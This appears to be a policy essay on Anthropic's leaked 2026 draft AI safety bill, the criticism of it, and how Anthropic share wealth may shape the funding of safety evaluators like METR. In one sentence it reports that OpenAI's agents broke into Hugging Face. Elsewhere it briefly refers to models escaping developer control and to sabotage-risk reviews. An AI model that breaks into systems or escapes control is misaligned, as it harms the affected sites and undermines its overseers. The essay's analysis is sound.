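In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for binding rules in addition to transparency. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said state laws should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that the company was then preparing its stock market listing and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk.

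Some congressional offices asked what the framework would look like as a bill. Anthropic's staff drafted one and shared it with a few of those offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

The draft would require frontier developers to have outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, examine their models and practices for catastrophic risk. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft also covers security, models that escape their developer's control, and the use of AI to automate AI research.

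The government could block a model only under strict conditions:

- The danger is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped control.
- The Commerce Department convinces a federal court, which decides "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

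No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and people harmed by AI could still sue under state common law.

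### How it differs from the FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, treats Anthropic's draft as a variation on that bill, while Anthropic describes the draft as a translation of its own framework. Both texts would require outside evaluation and would override state laws on frontier AI.

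*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the closest comparison of Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft also makes it much harder to block a model than the FRONTIER Act does, and only Anthropic's draft takes that power away from the states. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on security, escaped models and automated research.

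The draft is also rigid, because the Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would override state laws too, so only Congress could tighten the rules, and Anthropic itself says that AI is changing too fast for slow institutions.

Safety advocates had also objected to the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft also added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which would have helped laboratories that train very large models before they earn much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good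 unless Congress narrowed its preemption. Anthropic's draft kept the preemption, which he disliked most, and weakened some of the other provisions.

### The objections and Anthropic's answers

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry". The draft requires a court deciding whether to block a model to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public, but doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. His reaction is some evidence against the suspicion that Encode serves OpenAI's competitors, since he was attacking Anthropic, the most obvious of them.

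Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He defended the court's role by comparing it to how judges handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law.

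Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected most of this. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino's own comparison supports this, because American workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the government's only view inside a laboratory might come from an evaluator the laboratory had chosen. He thought Anthropic was "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

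Calvin then listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop a promise to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's October answer. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He also listed steps that had cost the company money, such as using strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these steps had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

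Amodei went further in a post on X in early December, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed in full in Chinese. He took responsibility for two errors, packaging the text to look like a complete bill and making its preemption too broad. He said he had not read it because the company was not yet seriously trying to pass a law. He wrote that Anthropic would in future support federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum, which states could exceed.

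He had not read the draft, so he is less likely to have personally designed it to protect the company. But this does little to answer the conflict-of-interest charge against the company, because its staff wrote a draft that protected it and took it to Congress.

Amodei also said he preferred courts because an agency that can block any model at its own discretion never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving models too easily, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge will examine models more carefully. This is plausible, though he gave no example, and it answers only part of the criticism. A law could make the Commerce Department justify its decisions in court and still require the judge to weigh the harm on both sides, or allow a short emergency block while the judge decides. Amodei admitted that Anthropic was not free of bias, and asked critics not to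 dismiss its views automatically because of its interests.

### Who would gain from the draft

Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening governments into regulating too much, and a year later safety advocates accused it of asking for too little regulation. Both charges assume that the company was acting in its own interest, but the laws it would want depend on what that interest was. If Anthropic wanted to raise its rivals' costs, it would want strict duties that it could meet more easily than they could, whereas if it mainly feared the government, it would want weak enforcement against everyone. Most of the draft looks more like an attempt to weaken enforcement.

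| Provision | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of frontier developers | Slight advantage for Anthropic over developers that test less |
| Evaluators who certify themselves | Saves every large developer money, and helps careless ones most |
| Blocking only by court order | Protects every large developer, and Anthropic more than most |
| Preemption of state frontier laws | Spares every large developer from differing state rules |
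| Security and automated-research rules | Cost every large developer something, and those with weak security more |

The second row is evidence against the theory that Anthropic supports regulation to raise its rivals' costs. Anthropic believes its safety work is better than its competitors'. If so, it would benefit from strict audits that exposed their weaker work, but it asked for lax audits.

The court requirement is the provision that most clearly favours Anthropic. The government had already stopped one of its models, Fable 5, in a way Mowshowitz called ad hoc, and the company was in a long quarrel with the administration. As an invented example, if there were a 10% chance each year that officials would block an Anthropic model for three months, costing the company $5 billion in profit, and the draft cut that chance to 2%, Anthropic would save an average of $400 million a year. A competitor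 on better terms with the White House, whose chance fell from 3% to 1%, would save $100 million. If Anthropic's saving lasted forever and investors discounted it at 10% a year, it would add $4 billion to the company's value and $40 million to Tallinn's 1% stake. Such a benefit could easily exceed the cost of writing risk plans.

There is also a legitimate reason to want that protection. An administration that can stop any model without explanation could punish a company for its politics. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously, though he thinks the draft got the balance wrong.

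Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry's weakening of rules against the public interest. It fits the safety advocates' complaint better than ordinary regulatory capture does. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the complaint is so far unproven because policy has not changed. Congress has not passed the draft bill, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite it. Hashim's view that the company's business interests had won out is still a reasonable reading of the draft.

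### An Anthropic investor who opposes its rules

Owning shares in Anthropic does not determine people's views on regulation. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, has invested in Anthropic but does not support the rules it asks for. At a Reuters conference in Austin in September 2026, he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous" and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he was objecting mainly to people close to the two companies who fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Brockman, at least, had paid for a campaign against stricter rules.

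If Lonsdale's theory is right, he was speaking against his own financial interest. An oligopoly earns higher profits than a competitive industry, and he owns part of one of the companies he expects to form the oligopoly. In the same appearance he said, "I'm proud to be an investor in Anthropic".

His other investments complicate this, because 8VC backs many technology companies, including the weapons maker Anduril, and some of them might suffer if a few AI developers controlled policy. Nobody has published the size of his Anthropic stake, so it may matter less to him than those companies do. His remarks, like Tallinn's BBC interview, also carried little risk.

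Lonsdale's case shows that a critic cannot infer an investor's position on regulation from the shares alone. Tallinn wants stricter rules than Anthropic does, and Lonsdale wants looser ones. Each man's general opinions about technology and government were consistent with his position before the question of Anthropic's profits arose, and those opinions probably explain the difference better than their shares do.

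Many of Anthropic's first investors campaign for AI safety, perhaps because they were already worried about AI when they invested. In 2021 the company was small and known mainly for its founders' worries about AI, so it attracted investors who shared them. Tallinn had held his beliefs for about ten years by then. A critic who saw only that these investors own shares and campaign for AI safety might mistakenly conclude that the shares had produced their beliefs.

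Amodei's December post also hints that investors disagree about regulation. He wrote that while Anthropic was negotiating over SB 1047 in 2024, an investor made an extreme, mafia-style threat to force the company to oppose the bill completely. He did not name the investor or say whether the person owned shares in Anthropic.

### The training delay and the release pause

In September 2026 Sacks urged Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would slow down to some extent. The company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against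 misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI.

Amodei also asked Congress to impose rules on every frontier developer, a request that was poorly received outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The rules would include mandatory testing, almost as much access for evaluators as employees have, and waiting periods before AI helps build its successors. They are much stricter than the leaked draft.

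The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic is giving up. The gap is unsurprising because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not agreed to stop. The estimate does not cover the release pause, which is meant to prevent misuse of finished models.

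What Anthropic gives up by delaying is better evidence of its motives than the estimate of how much time the world gains. A critic might call the delay mere show if it gains little time because other companies don't delay, but Anthropic would still lose revenue. If the next model would have earned an extra $300 million a week, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $1.8 billion. That is about 0.12% of its value at the listing, and $18 million for an investor with 1%.

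The true cost could be much lower. Customers may buy the new model later, and Anthropic can use the idle chips for other work. Anthropic would also want better security anyway for commercial reasons, because it protects its models from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but outsiders cannot tell whether the run would have been ready to start on time.

The pause on releases probably costs Anthropic more, because competitors can sell new models while it holds its own back. No law required the pause, and it does not burden anyone else, so the theory of raising rivals' costs cannot explain it. The pause is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than anything in Anthropic's lobbying.

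Anthropic can still use an unreleased model internally, however, and the 14-day wait limits that use only briefly. A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers loses sales but may pull ahead in research. The announcement could also win goodwill from a Congress that seems more likely to regulate AI from January.

The October draft would be no less self-interested if Anthropic sincerely feared AI. The company may believe both that its models are dangerous and that it should decide when to stop them. The November steps fit both beliefs well, because Anthropic chose them and can end them when it likes. It would give up more by supporting a bill that let the government stop its models quickly in an emergency without Anthropic's consent.

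## Safety groups whose funding depends on Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's leaked draft and Amodei's later request to Congress rely on outside evaluators to judge how dangerous a developer's models are. Non-profits do much of this work today, and some of their donors own shares in Anthropic. Critics have therefore shifted their attention from the donors to the groups. Even if Moskovitz and Tuna never spend their Anthropic gains on themselves, those gains could pay for the people who inspect Anthropic. Those inspectors would then have a reason to want the share price to rise.

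A rough formula shows how strong that reason is, assuming the funder's grants rise and fall with its assets:

change in a group's income = share of its income from the funder × share of the funder's assets in Anthropic × change in the share price

Suppose a group gets 60% of its income from a foundation that has 45% of its assets in Anthropic shares. A rule that lowers the share price by 0.5% would cost the group 0.135% of its income, or $13,500 if its budget is $10 million. Hardly anyone would soften a report for that. But if the group helped to shut Anthropic down, it would lose 27% of its income. The group therefore has little financial incentive to oppose ordinary rules, but a much stronger one to oppose proposals to shut the company down.

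### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard. Little of that can have come from Anthropic shares, which were hard to sell until November 2026. But a rising share price can affect grants before anyone sells. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that the organization "might grow a lot".

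Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the listing price. In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. They may have to keep most of their shares until November 2027.

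The founders would not lose control by giving their shares away. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Under this structure, each founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help to decide how to cast those votes, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder could therefore fund a safety group while helping to control the company the group studies.

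About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. For every share a longer-serving employee pledges, the company adds three, and it matches newer employees' gifts one for one. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in stock brings a charity $4 million. The employee picks the charity, but Anthropic supplies most of the money. Its other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Charities may wait years for the money, because some employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

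Anthropic controls the fourth source. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it might make large donations to non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes campaign groups such as Public First Action but apparently not research groups or evaluators.

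The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. If the share price reached $124.50 and the board added the shares, the fund would hold nearly 1.2 billion shares worth about $148 billion, more than twice the fund's value at the listing price. A charity that relied on the fund would be more exposed to changes in Anthropic's share price than an ordinary shareholder.

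| Source | Value at the $83 listing price | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former shares | Perhaps $10 billion | The non-profit that holds them, which the couple have not named |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each co-founder |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $20 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Each employee |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |

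The employee figures are adapted from a TechCrunch estimate reported by Canelakes. Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but the field is so small that even a tiny share would transform it. One thousandth of the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match combined would be about $66 million. METR, probably the best-known evaluator of AI models, spent $8.2 million in the year summarised in Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*.

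Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that some critics think AI companies give to charity to win goodwill from a worried public. Anthropic could gain this goodwill even if every group it supported remained independent.

### Who funds METR

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in October 2025 it published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, and also supported work on AI misuse at RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

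METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. The list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so either could still have donated, but it doesn't support the claim that METR depends on Moskovitz's money.

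METR has two other links to Anthropic's first investors. One of its supporters is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. Tallinn still owns his Anthropic shares, and they are worth more than Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake. The first thing to check for dependence on Anthropic's share price is therefore how much of METR's budget Tallinn's fund provides.

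METR also has personal ties to Open Philanthropy. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, which says he is no longer affiliated with it. Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, is on METR's technical staff.

Anthropic and other developers give METR free use of their models, which METR acknowledges is significant. METR uses the models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and has not published what the access is worth. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can cut off its access, whatever happens to the developer's share price. For METR, this seems a more serious conflict than its donors' investments.

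METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and mentioned the free access. At the time, METR also accepted gifts from lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped taking them to stay independent, even though this shuts it out of the roughly $66 billion that Anthropic's employees and its match may provide.

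As worded, the ban does not cover former employees or investors. An employee's donation to a pooled fund, such as one run by Longview Philanthropy, could also partly go to METR without the employee requesting it.

When Anthropic's share price rises, METR's donors may have more to give, but METR's researchers also cost more, because METR competes with AI companies for researchers and Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Barnes said that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made hiring harder.

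### Bass's self-reinforcing network

Bass put METR at the centre of what he called the "Anthropic Network". In his account, Good Ventures funds almost all of the network with money from Anthropic shares. Some of the money pays for frightening journalism through the Tarbell Center, which supports reporters who cover AI, and some pays for METR to assess the dangers. He argued that as Anthropic grows, the warnings get louder and the evaluators get richer, and that all of these groups have a financial interest in the company's survival. He concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

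The public evidence contradicts that conclusion, because METR takes no money from Anthropic. Sharing a donor with a company is different from being paid by it. If a foundation owns airline shares and also funds crash investigators, the investigators don't work for the airline. They might still hesitate to recommend grounding its planes, but the airline could not dismiss them. Bass could have cited the free model access that Anthropic gives METR, but his post does not mention it.

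He also exaggerated what would happen if Anthropic failed. Groups that depend on the couple's money would face cuts, and some might close, but Good Ventures had billions of dollars before it could have received the Anthropic shares.

The Tarbell Center's work can also hurt Anthropic. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of its publication Transformer, wrote one of the most damaging articles about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Articles about the dangers of AI can make Anthropic's models seem impressive, but they can also turn legislators and customers against the company.

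The network reinforces itself only if the warnings make Anthropic more valuable. Bass suggested that they do so through publicity and eventual regulatory capture. But the laws these groups have helped to pass, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bring Anthropic almost no benefit. Bass also predicted that Anthropic might "create hysteria until American AI slows down", which would reduce the sales its investors are counting on. If the warnings had that effect, the network would not reinforce itself, because Anthropic's growth would fund a campaign to restrain it.

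Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published in The Next Web, called independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Berger had said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Stan's main example was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI had hired Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

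In Redwood's case the bias could run the other way. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so anyone who wanted Anthropic shares to rise would have preferred harsh findings about OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's work. But a group that discloses its donors' Anthropic shares only when it assesses Anthropic will leave such conflicts undisclosed.

### Selection without instructions

Some effective altruists worry that donations could shift influence among safety groups without bribery, dishonesty or any donor telling a group what to conclude. Anthropic hired many people from their movement, and its success made those people rich. These new donors will often ask the same advisers where to give and hear the same opinions from colleagues and friends. They will tend to support groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued existence, such as those that design tests or study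 how to make models safer. Groups that want to stop Anthropic will receive less. Over time, the better-funded groups will hire more people and have more influence.

Hiring strengthens the effect. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom apply to Anthropic, so few of them will have shares to give away.

One reply to the charge is that people are entitled to fund work they believe in, and that doing so does not give them control of the groups they fund. Supporters of the charge answer that the trouble starts when a group depends so heavily on its donors' money that it could not risk publishing findings that threatened them, even if it has no such findings now. Drug companies that pay for doctors' continuing education can similarly influence what doctors learn without anyone telling a lie.

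The problem may be worse in AI safety than in other charitable fields because donors get little feedback. A malaria charity can count its nets and check whether fewer children die. A group trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has no comparable measure, so donors rely on experts to judge its work. Many of those experts work at AI companies or at groups with the same funders. If they share a mistaken opinion, the results of the grants may not reveal it.

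Proponents made predictions in early 2026 about what would happen within five years if they were right:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators friendlier to Anthropic, unless it finds large government or other non-industry funding.

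They also say they would be proved wrong if the field got more than half of its funding from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. This outcome is possible, since government institutes and foundations with no ties to effective altruism already fund the field.

These predictions would only partly test the argument. The first would show how concentrated the funding is, but not whether it biases anybody. The second could come true because donors think binding limits are unachievable or unwise. METR may well grow more slowly than its competitors, but that might show only how much funding it loses by refusing employees' money.

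Researchers could learn more by following individual groups. The argument would look weaker if donors with Anthropic shares kept funding a group at the same rate after it published something damaging to the company. It would look much stronger if they repeatedly cut grants after such reports, but not after equally harsh reports about OpenAI.

### The groups' record on Anthropic

In October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This shows that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. It is weaker evidence of independence than a finding that a model was too dangerous to use, because an evaluator that depended on Anthropic could also question the method and endorse the conclusion. However, METR may have endorsed the conclusion because it was true.

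SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades how well AI developers manage risk, has produced similarly mixed evidence. In July 2025 it rated every company it examined "weak" or worse, but ranked Anthropic highest.

Many people in the wider safety movement have turned against Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that prominent figures once sympathetic to the company now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI autonomously building more powerful AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to them.

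An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful developers can also succeed commercially. Its critics think such a company still speeds up the AI race.

The break is hard to reconcile with Bass's claim of an "ideological monoculture". The protesters were asking for a ban that would directly affect Anthropic, and Nathan Calvin of Encode had attacked the company's draft bill a month earlier. The break is much weaker evidence against the selection argument, which is only that Anthropic's angry critics will have less money than its friends. Most of the new money will not be available until 2027, so it is too early to say whether critics will have less.

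### What medicine does about industry money

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2017 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service must tell their institution about related financial interests worth more than $5,000. Cochrane refuses industry sponsorship for its reviews and requires at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last, to have no financial conflict.

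METR's ban on company money is comparable to Cochrane's. But the medical rules mostly concern a company's payments to a researcher, or the researcher's own shares. They would seldom cover a charity that owns shares in a drug company and funds a laboratory that tests that company's drugs. Safety groups need additional rules for donors like Tallinn.

Disclosure would be the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists every donation of at least $70,000 to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. FAR.AI, another safety research group, offers its tax returns for download on its *We are committed to transparency* page. METR could publish amounts as Epoch does. Any of these groups could also state whether each large donor owns shares in AI companies, so that legislators would not have to work it out from investment announcements and tax returns.

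Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It suits individuals, such as a METR researcher whose partner owns Anthropic shares. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. But a whole group can't recuse itself from its own budget. The grantmaker would have to recuse itself instead, as Good Ventures could from policy grants.

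FAR.AI charges AI developers for its consulting so that its donors do not subsidise them, and it promises strict safeguards for its independence. METR charges nothing but accepts free use of developers' models. A developer could threaten to take its business away from FAR.AI or to cut off METR's access. A law that required developers to give qualified evaluators access would remove the threat to METR at no cost to its donors.

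Groups can also reduce their dependence by finding more funders. METR's *Why donate?* describes a wide range of donors as the basis of its independence, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* makes a similar point. Having more donors helps only if their wealth doesn't rise and fall together. Five donors who all made their money from Anthropic would offer little protection if its share price collapsed.

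An endowment would protect a group better, provided the donor sold the shares first and the group invested the proceeds widely. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A $100 million endowment that spent 5% a year could pay for one of them indefinitely, and the donor could not take the money back after an unwelcome report. Donors may dislike this because they would also lose the power to stop funding bad work.

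The Wellcome Trust shows that a charity can stop depending on one company. It once owned all of the drug company Wellcome, so its grants depended on sales of the company's medicines. The trust began selling its shares in 1986 and sold the last of its controlling interest to Glaxo in 1995. It invested the proceeds widely and is now one of the world's largest funders of medical research.

Public funding would remove safety groups' dependence on Anthropic's share price. METR already has support from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests. An American administration in a dispute with Anthropic might reward an evaluator for finding the company's models dangerous, while one that wanted fast growth might cut the budget of any group that warned of danger.

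Italy partly addressed this problem in medicine by charging drug companies a levy on their promotional spending and using it to fund independent research. A similar levy on large AI developers could pay for evaluators chosen by a public body. The money would still come from the industry, but no developer could pick its own evaluator or withhold payment after a bad result. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, each developer could have chosen and paid its own evaluator. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not intended to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight of them. If Congress gives evaluators that role, it will have to decide who pays them.
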